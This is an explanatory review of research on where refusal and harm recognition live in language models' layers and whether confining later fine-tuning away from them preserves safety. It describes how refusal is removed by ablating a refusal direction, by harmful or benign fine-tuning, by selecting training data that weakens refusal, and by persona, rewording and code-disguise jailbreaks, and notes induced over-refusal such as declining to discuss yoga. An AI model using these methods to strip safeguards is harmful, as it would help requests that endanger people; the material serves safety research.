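# Safety-mediating layers in language models and the placement of adapters and memory layers

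## Background: layers, learning after release, and the argument for placement

A language model's safety-mediating layers are those that matter most, by some stated measurement, to its refusal of harmful requests or its internal judgement that a request is harmful. Researchers have found such layers in a band around the middle of several open models. This finding has led to a proposal to keep later learning out of that band in models that are still trained after release, either by preventing training from changing the band or by putting the parts that learn elsewhere. Most of the experiments measure refusal, which is easy to count, although safety covers more than that.

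### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that safety researchers often use, has 32 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a second vector and adds it to the first. The running total for each token is the residual stream. If h(l) stands for the stream as it enters layer l, and a(l) for what that layer adds, then

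h(l + 1) = h(l) + a(l)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, chooses one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens, and a feedforward network (or MLP) then processes each token's stream separately. Both multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers learned in training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. At any depth, the stream is the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Information that one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints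 that some components do this by reading information and adding its negative. What a layer adds depends on both its own weights and the stream that reaches it.

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### Refusal training, fine-tuning and freezing

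A model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This pretraining also gives it knowledge of poisons and malware, so providers train it further before release to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names the two usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that this further training leaves the harmful knowledge in place but changes what the model does with it, so that it refuses harmful requests instead of complying.

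Refusal training can leave a model complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured both failures in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 5.8% of the harmful requests in their selection from HarmBench, a standard test set, but it also refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests and refused 13.0% of the harmless ones. A method that "preserves refusal" can therefore leave a model refusing too many harmless requests or too few harmful ones.

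Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. If θ stands for all the model's weights, fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ such that the model with weights θ + Δθ assigns high probability to the desired answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Freezing a weight prevents training from changing it. A layer whose weights are frozen still processes every token.

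### Adapters and memory layers

The most common way to fine-tune with nearly everything frozen is the adapter that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the layer now uses

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior until training begins. A square attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has 98,304 numbers, about one for every 1,500 in the original matrix. A developer can attach adapters to any subset of the model's weight matrices.

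A memory layer offers a different way to make small updates. It holds a large table of entries, each pairing a key vector with a value vector. For each token, the layer computes a query from the incoming vector, finds the few keys most similar to it, and returns a weighted average of their values, with more weight on closer matches. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) compares this to attention, except that the keys and values are trained weights rather than computed from the current text. The table can grow very large because each token uses so little of it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, trained a model in which the memory replaces one feedforward network. This memory has a million entries, and each token reads 32 of them through each of four separate lookups. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which proposed an early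 design of this kind, points out that each training input also changes only a handful of entries. Some recent production models include a related kind of memory, a table in which they look up entries by short runs of consecutive tokens.

### Why developers confine learning after release

Most deployed models do not learn between releases. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases abilities the model already had. Lin and colleagues taught a model of 1.3 billion parameters a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA, and by 11% after sparse memory finetuning, their method of updating only a small selection of memory entries. Training only a small module therefore does not guarantee that a model will retain what it knew, though the most narrowly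 confined updates did the least damage in this experiment.

Repeated updates make the problem worse. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) observes that updates to a deployed model never stop, so any disturbance of the shared weights that accumulates will eventually erode the general abilities people use the model for. It treats where to put new knowledge in the model as the practical question. The common answer is to freeze most of the weights and train only a small part, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical overview, defines continual learning for language models this way. It adds that providers make such updates centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

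Adapters also have operational advantages. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that one server can hold many adapters for the same base model and use them side by side, and that training an adapter takes far less computer memory than training the whole network. Adapters are easy to undo, since subtracting BA from the combined matrix restores the original W, whereas undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old model.

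### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

A model can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests in this way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful intent. They gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the share of answers graded 5 rose for both models. It also rose when they repeated the experiment with a second harmless dataset. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it forgets other things, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

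Newer models have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning every weight on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca was enough to remove most refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a setup closer to a model that keeps learning. They trained rank-16 adapters on three tasks (writing code, summarizing German news, and answering science questions), merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. In all six possible task orders, the model complied with more harmful requests at the end than at the start.

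| Study | Model | Harmless training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
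| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | three tasks in sequence, LoRA | 5.8% | 33.5% |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral-7B-Instruct | three tasks in sequence, LoRA | 52.1% | 68.7% |

The studies used different test sets and judges, so rows can be reliably compared only within a study. The training recipes also differ. For their full fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues made five passes over the data, with much smaller batches and a learning rate two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage, so the difference in recipes probably accounts for part of the gap between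 16% and 75%.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, adapters reduced the harm but did not remove it. LoRA training left the Llama model's refusal intact with 100 examples but not with 5,000. Qwen2.5 held up better, at 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even LoRA training on grade-school mathematics problems substantially reduces safety, though less than training on harmful data does. On Llama-3-8B, the sequence of three tasks also cut refusals of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 72.4% to 12.3%, so the model had become less inclined to refuse in general.

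### The argument for placement

Developers want models that keep learning, then, and ordinary learning wears refusal down. The argument for placement promises a way out. It has four premises:

1. An identifiable band of layers computes the model's safety behaviour.
2. If the weights of that band do not change, the band goes on computing the same thing.
3. If the band goes on computing the same thing, the model goes on refusing.
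4. A module outside the band can still learn what its developers want it to learn.

The conclusion is that placing the module outside the band protects safety at little cost.

Premise 1 comes from research on how models work internally. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified a short run of adjacent middle layers as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones, and proposed a fine-tuning method, SPPFT, that freezes them. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) group this with similar findings, such as a refusal direction, which is a direction in the residual stream whose presence makes the model refuse and whose removal stops it refusing. They remark that each such finding suggests the same defence, protecting the place it identifies.

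The second premise relies on the fact that a layer's weights determine what it adds to the stream for a given input, so freezing them preserves that rule. An adapter inside the band does not change the layer's original weights W, but the layer now computes with W + BA, so its effective weights have changed. The band therefore counts as unchanged only if it contains no adapter.

A band in the middle of the network adds to the stream, and later layers turn what it adds into the words of the answer. Premise 3 is that they will continue to do so as before. The protection follows from premises 1 to 3 together.

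The words "at little cost" come from premise 4. The best general evidence for this premise is that small modules learn well. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and falls behind only when the data exceed what the adapter can hold. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, such an adapter has about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. However, these adapters were placed throughout the network, so the results are evidence about a module's size but not its position.

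The argument supports two designs. A developer can freeze the band and train some or all of the remaining layers, or freeze the entire original model and add one small module, such as a memory layer, away from the band. The argument leaves the contents of the new training data open for both designs. The data may be entirely harmless, include a few harmful examples by accident, or come from an attacker who wants to remove the refusals. The last case is severe. After fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers of the most harmful grade to 88.8% of Qi and colleagues' requests, up from 1.8%.

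## Judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate steps

Premise 1 refers to the layers that compute a model's "safety behaviour", which could mean any of several steps. To turn down a request for malware, a model has to represent the request as harmful, settle on refusing, and then produce a reply such as "I cannot help with that". Each step may depend mainly on different layers. A developer who freezes the layers that recognise harm may therefore leave the layers that produce the refusal unfrozen.

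Safety could also mean that the model is unable to write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a selected set of weights sharply reduced harmful answers but largely preserved the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, explain why they are harmful and tell them from benign ones. Research on placement mostly concerns recognition and refusal, which are easy to confuse because a well-trained model usually refuses the requests it recognises as harmful.

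### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction ended. Chat models wrap every instruction in a template, a fixed set of marker tokens that shows where the user's message stops and the reply begins. The recordings came from the template tokens that follow the instruction. For a given layer and token, the candidate direction is a difference of means:

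r = (average stream on harmful instructions) − (average stream on harmless instructions)

Topic, length and wording vary within each set and mostly average out, so the difference keeps what the harmful instructions share and the harmless ones lack. This calculation gives one candidate for every combination of layer and template token. The researchers kept the candidate that most affected refusal on a separate set of instructions without otherwise changing the model much.

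Adding r to the stream at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers then did the reverse and removed the stream's component along r at every layer and every token. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but now they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers, according to a separate classifier. Other abilities hardly changed. Llama-3-70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes that are close to what models refuse.

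The chosen directions came from relative depths between 0.26 (layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2-70B) and 0.78 (layer 62 of 80 in Qwen-72B). In nine of the 13 models the depth was between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are weak evidence that models compute refusal in their middle layers. The search left out the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output might only suppress the word "I" that opens many refusals. The experiment also removed the direction at all layers at once, so although it shows that refusal depends on a direction in the stream, it can't show which layers write it there.

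Later work also qualified the claim that refusal is mediated by a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another.

The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so r might represent the harmfulness of the request, the upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

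### The harmfulness direction

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the prompt lacks the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. The last instruction token and the last template token can both attend to the whole request, so something relevant to refusal must happen between them.

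To find out what each position encodes, the researchers took harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the residual streams for these prompts with those for harmful instructions the model had refused and harmless ones it had accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the streams grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful instruction lay closer to other harmful instructions. At the last token of the template, the streams grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, and the same instruction lay closer to the harmless ones that the model had accepted.

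This grouping could also arise if the template token carries a judgement of harmfulness too and the model misjudged these prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore used steering, which means adding a direction to the stream and watching how the output changes. They computed a harmfulness direction as a difference of means at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

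Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers then described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. The model therefore had to answer with an agreeable word if it judged the request harmful and a negative one if it judged the request harmless.

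| Request in the question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The bomb example shows the difference between the two directions most clearly. Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means that making a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harmfulness would have reinforced "Certainly". The refusal direction pushed the model towards a negative word regardless of what the word implied, while the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether the request could cause harm.

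The test also suggests that the refusal direction is rather shallow and may control the words that usually open a refusal more than any general decision to decline. It produced "No" when the format called for that answer, even though answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that refusal directions are fairly consistent across kinds of risk, whereas harmfulness directions can differ between them.

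### The two directions during the answer

These measurements all stop at the end of the prompt. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended them to the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each answer. The difference in this average between harmful and benign answers gave a harmfulness direction for the answer, and the difference between refusals and harmful answers gave a refusal direction.

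They then looked at successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Three kinds of jailbreak left different traces in the prompt:

- Prompts that give the model a fictional persona left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Prompts that reword the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, although the refusal signal was active.
- Prompts that disguise the request as computer code suppressed both.

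Both signals returned once the model began to answer. For the persona and rewording attacks, they rose to about the level of ordinary harmful answers. The code attack produced a weaker response, but one still distinct from benign text. The model could represent the content as harmful while writing it, even where it had not represented the request that way. Chua and colleagues attribute the model's failure to stop to timing, since the signals return after the prompt has already determined the course of the answer. A strong refusal signal in the middle of an answer did not reliably end it, which limits what one can infer from the refusal direction.

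The separation between harmfulness and refusal also depended on depth. At layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the two concepts, taken from both prompt and response, were not clearly separated. At layer 27, each concept kept roughly the same direction from prompt to response, and the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular. Similar structure appeared in five model families. This complicates attempts to locate safety in the middle layers, because a difference between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 12 of this model could reflect either concept.

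The training method built on this finding, also called HARC, trains an adapter so that harmful material moves the stream along both directions together, in the prompt and in the response. In Llama, the training objective acted on the stream at layers 25 to 28. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. These results fit the idea that the models were vulnerable because recognition and refusal were weakly linked. However, the method also trained the models directly on written refusals, so coupling the two directions may not explain the whole drop.

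### What survives harmful fine-tuning

Unlike a jailbreak, harmful fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It can reverse the model's refusals without erasing its recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token remained largely unchanged. They suggest using this signal as a built-in filter. On Qwen2, such a filter correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

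Lee and colleagues tested the same question more severely and got more mixed results. They used 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts to train a probe on the original model. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and labels a prompt harmful if the sum exceeds a threshold. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, after which it refused at most 6% of harmful test requests, and applied the unchanged probe to the same 400 prompts. They did this for every combination of six models, four depths and three training runs, 72 in total.

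They scored the probe by AUROC and by accuracy at the original threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Accuracy was much worse. It ranged from 0.50, which is what guessing would give, to 0.95, and was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 cells.

Both results can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy depends on which side of the threshold each score falls on. Suppose harmful prompts originally score between 1 and 3, benign prompts score between −3 and −1, and the threshold is 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, harmful prompts score between −3 and −1 and benign ones between −7 and −5. Every harmful prompt still ranks above every benign one, so the AUROC remains 1. But all the scores are now below 0, so the probe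 classifies every prompt as benign and its accuracy is 50%.

Consistent with this, accuracy was lower when the scores had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80. In a follow-up on four of the models, with 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, accuracy at the old threshold was often close to one third, the same as labeling every prompt benign.

The probe's ranking of prompts by harmfulness held up better than any usable threshold, but moving the threshold recovered some of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues reset it using only benign prompts, so that the probe would classify about 5% of them as harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, this improved accuracy in eight of 12 cells and reduced it in the other four. On prompts new to the probe, average accuracy in the same model rose from 0.60 to 0.71, with harmful and benign prompts weighted equally.

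The surviving order is imperfect evidence of recognition, because some of the probe's success requires little more than vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846, although the probe beat it in 67 of the 72 cells. Models that never had refusal training also separate the same prompts almost as well. A probe shows only that information is present in the stream, not whether the model's later layers use it. A later layer that responds only above a fixed level could fail in the same way as the fixed threshold.

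Zhao and colleagues' work may help explain this result. Lee and colleagues read the stream at the last token of the prompt, where the earlier experiments had found mostly the refusal signal. The original model would refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, so the probe may have learned to use both the refusal and harmfulness signals. If so, fine-tuning that removed the refusal signal would lower the scores of harmful prompts, but the remaining harmfulness signal would keep them ranked above benign ones. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

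### Protecting recognition without protecting refusal

If a model can still recognize harmful requests after it stops refusing them, the choice of layers depends on which of the two abilities a developer wants to protect. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced recognition and refusal in 18 pairs of models, each a pretrained model and the same model after further training as an assistant. They measured how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what each attention or feedforward component adds to the residual stream. They also measured how much each addition raised the score of refusal words relative to compliant ones, and whether the increase was larger for harmful prompts.

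Harmfulness was easier to read from attention than from the feedforward networks in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. In all 18 assistant models, the feedforward networks contributed more than attention to refusal words. The further training that produced the assistant models strengthened that contribution in every pair but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read. It also shifted the contribution towards the output, raising the final quarter of the layers' median share of the feedforward networks' positive contribution to refusal from 23% to 64%.

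One reason to be cautious about this measure is that it converts the stream into word scores at every depth, while the model does so only after the last layer. An earlier layer could settle whether the model refuses, in a form that does not yet resemble any refusal word. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found signs of this in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. When they added the harmfulness direction at layer 8 for each new token, the model refused 93% of a set of harmful requests it had previously answered. The refusal rate fell to 47% when they added it at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They conclude that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. The components that contributed most to the refusal words were in layers 14 to 18.

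In the same model, recognition of harm can stay intact while refusal varies. At layer 11, its harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were almost the same (cosine similarity of about 0.9), yet it refused less reliably in the Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan examined only this model in depth, but a second one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also produced its refusals late and complied with more harmful prompts in Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%).

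Premise 1 therefore needs to specify whether it is about judging a request harmful or refusing it. The evidence for the layers that SPPFT freezes, for example, concerns the ability to tell malicious queries from normal ones. Freezing those layers could preserve the model's judgement of harmfulness while still letting training change how later layers respond to it. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which refusal disappeared even though the early and middle layers were frozen. The late layers are no safer for new learning, because a developer who puts an adapter in the last quarter of the network to avoid the middle band would be training the layers that contribute most to refusal by Weng and colleagues' measure.

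## How safety-mediating layers are located, and why the answers differ

Premise 1 depends on being able to find the band. Researchers have looked for it by comparing a model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, by strengthening and weakening its weights, by copying states from an intact model into a damaged one, and by erasing the refusal direction from individual parts of layers. The layers they found lie from an eighth to four fifths of the way through the network. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because the methods measure different things.

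### Comparing prompts, then scaling weights

The bands that SPPFT freezes come from a two-stage search in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. The first stage runs normal and malicious questions through a model and compares the residual streams at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer. It measures how much two streams differ by the angle between them. Any two questions differ in topic and wording, so a normal and a malicious question would form some angle even if the model did not represent harm at all. Pairs of normal questions therefore serve as the baseline:

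gap(l) = average angle(normal, malicious) − average angle(normal, normal)

The gap is close to zero in the early layers, then widens over several layers and levels off. The initial estimate of the band runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where its growth first slows.

A gap shows that the streams differ, but the difference might not affect the answer. The second stage therefore changes the weights and counts refusals. It uses 721 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process. A model refuses only some of these, so the count can rise or fall as refusal becomes stronger or weaker. Plainly harmful requests would be less useful because a well-trained model already refuses nearly all of them.

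The full procedure is:

1. Compute the gap at every layer and take the initial band, from layer i to layer j.
2. Multiply the weights in layers i to j by a constant slightly above or below 1, and count refusals on the 721 questions.
3. Keep i fixed and try other values of j. Choose the one that gives the most refusals if the constant is above 1, or the fewest if it is below 1.
4. Keep the new j fixed and choose i in the same way.

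Steps 3 and 4 are based on the idea that extending the band should keep changing the count as long as the added layers contribute to refusal. The search gave layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 for Google's gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

The procedure assumes that the relevant layers are adjacent, and it moves one boundary at a time, so a different pair of boundaries might have had a larger effect. The gap measures how differently the model represents malicious and normal questions, but the count measures how readily it refuses, which is a different step of safety behaviour. A model could refuse more of the 721 questions because it now judges them harmful or because it needs less reason to refuse, so the resulting band can't be clearly tied to either recognising harm or refusing.

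### Scaling one layer at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used a similar test for another purpose. They wanted to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken refusal, and needed a layer whose internal state would reveal them. They scaled each layer's weights separately and again counted refusals of harmless questions. For layer l and scaling factor α, they computed

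Δ(l, α) = refusals with weights × (1 + α) − refusals with weights × (1 − α)

k(l) = the larger of Δ(l, 0.1)/0.1 and Δ(l, 0.2)/0.2

They then chose the layer with the highest k. A layer scores high only if strengthening it produces more refusals than weakening it. The subtraction is useful because some changes can add refusals just by disrupting the model. If strengthening and weakening a layer each produced 30 extra refusals, the layer would score zero.

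The test identified layer 13 in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With factors above 0.2, many layers stopped following the earlier trend, which Li and colleagues attribute to confusion in the model. Even the factors they kept have a larger effect than their values suggest, because a feedforward network in these models applies three weight matrices whose effects multiply. Raising each matrix by 10% raises the network's output by roughly a third, and raising each by 20% raises it by roughly 70%.

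A second experiment supports the choice of layer 13. Li and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca by how much closer their state at a given layer was to that of harmful answers than to that of refusals. They did this for layers 11 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each time fine-tuning the model on the 1,000 examples nearest the harmful side. The ranking from layer 13 produced the most harmful model on all three test sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the examples chosen this way raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random Alpaca examples. The state at layer 13 therefore helps predict which examples will weaken refusal, but this doesn't establish that refusal happens there.

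The scaling test covered only layer 11 and above, on the grounds that earlier layers lack safety awareness. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had placed the safety layers of the same Llama 3 model at 6 to 12, so the scaling test left out five of the seven. Layer 13 scored higher than layers 11 and 12 but was never compared with layers 6 to 10.

### Copying an intact state into a damaged model

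Lee and colleagues broke refusal and then looked for where they could restore it. They fine-tuned six models with adapters on 5 to 100 harmful examples, then ran each original model and its damaged version on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's residual stream with the original's for every prompt and answer token. The damaged model's later layers then computed from the replaced stream.

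Copying the state at layer l discards everything the damaged layers up to l have computed but keeps the damaged weights above l. Copying at the last layer restores refusal almost by construction, so the refusal rate there is the ceiling. The floor is the refusal rate with no copying. The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer at which copying brings the refusal rate back to at least half the ceiling.

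In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the change was abrupt. Across three training runs, the model refused 0% to 5% of harmful prompts when the researchers copied the intact state at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and 90% to 93% at layer 18. Damaged layers 13 to 31 could therefore eliminate nearly all refusals even when they received an intact state, but damaged layers 16 to 31 could not. The half-ceiling rule hardly matters for these runs, because a threshold of a quarter or three quarters of the ceiling also gave layer 15 every time.

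Refusal might return simply because a foreign state derails the harmful answer. To check this, Lee and colleagues copied states that the original model had produced for other prompts:

| Source of the copied state | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
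| A benign prompt | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

States from benign prompts almost never caused refusal, so disruption does not explain the recovery. States from other harmful prompts restored about half of the refusal at layers 18 and 23 and nearly all of it at layer 27. This suggests that recovery in the middle of the network depends partly on whether the state matches the request. Near the top, a state from another harmful request works almost as well, probably because it mostly encodes the upcoming refusal by then.

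The restored state usually contains more than a single refusal signal. Lee and colleagues calculated the main direction in which the original and damaged states differed, and copied only the part of the difference along it. This achieved 0% to 39% of the effect of copying the full state in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer and training run, and 21% in Yi-1.5-9B. In OLMo-2-13B it achieved 89% at layer 17 and 100% at layer 22. Adding the original refusal direction back to the stream also worked poorly in Llama, where the best setting brought refusal to 37%, compared with 92% before the damage. In one Qwen2.5-14B setting it restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

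### Recovery depth changes with the training data

In all six models, the recovery depth was greater with 100 harmful examples than with the smallest number that removed refusal.

| Model | Smallest effective dose | Relative recovery depth at that dose | At 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
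| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

These figures are less precise than they appear. Lee and colleagues tested eight layers in each model, three layers apart in the 32-layer models and four or five apart in the deeper ones. The figures are averages over up to three training runs, and the low-dose result for OLMo-2-13B comes from a single run. In a separate batch of Llama-3.1-8B adapters, also trained on 100 examples, the result was layer 15 in every run, compared with an average of 17 in the table. The average depth also rose unevenly, with no change in any model between 50 and 100 examples.

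The six models also come from only four pretrained families, since Tulu-3-8B shares its pretrained model with Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo models belong to the same family. If dose had no effect, all four families would still show a deeper shift by chance one time in 16, so the evidence for the shift is only suggestive.

If it is real, recovery depth depends partly on the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was layer 12 after training on five harmful examples and about layer 17 after training on 100. A developer who protected the layers up to the recovery depth would therefore choose a different boundary if they measured it after mild damage rather than severe damage. Every run also used the same collection of harmful examples and the same training objective, so other data could move the boundary again.

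### Erasing the refusal direction from parts of layers

Whole layers are a coarse unit, since each combines attention with a feedforward network. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) treated the two parts as separate components and looked for those that write the refusal direction. In each of four models, they first found the layer where removing the direction from the residual stream produced the most harmful answers. The relative depths of these target layers ranged from 0.43 to 0.53. Only components below the target layer can contribute to the direction there.

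Siu and colleagues then erased the direction from the output of individual components before it reached the stream. If v is a component's output and r the refusal direction, the erased output is

v′ = v − (v · r / |r|²) r

The subtracted term is the part of v that points along r, so v′ has no component in that direction. They first erased r from every component below the target layer, then restored components one at a time. A quick first pass restored those that had little effect on how strongly harmful prompts moved the stream along r. A second pass used the model's actual answers. It restored the component that mattered least at each step and stopped when restoring another would have cut the rate of harmful answers by more than five percentage points.

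Each model had 10 to 13 components left, or 28% to 48% of those below the target layer. Erasing the direction from these alone produced 88% to 101% as many harmful answers as removing it from the stream at the target layer. The selected components were also fairly specific to refusal. In Phi-4-mini, erasing the direction from every component below the target layer cut the MMLU score by 22.4 points. Erasing it from only the selected components, along about half of the stream's dimensions, cut the score by 2.0 points.

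The selected components were few, but in every model they were spread over seven to nine layers, mostly because they included long runs of feedforward networks. In Mistral-Small-3.2, for example, they were the attention parts of layers 8 and 11 and the feedforward networks of layers 9 to 16. A developer who froze whole layers to cover all of these components would have to freeze a band about as wide as the ones SPPFT uses.

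Attention made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. It tended to push the residual stream along that direction only for harmful prompts, whereas the feedforward networks did so for both harmful and harmless ones. This fits the division between attention and feedforward networks that Weng and colleagues found.

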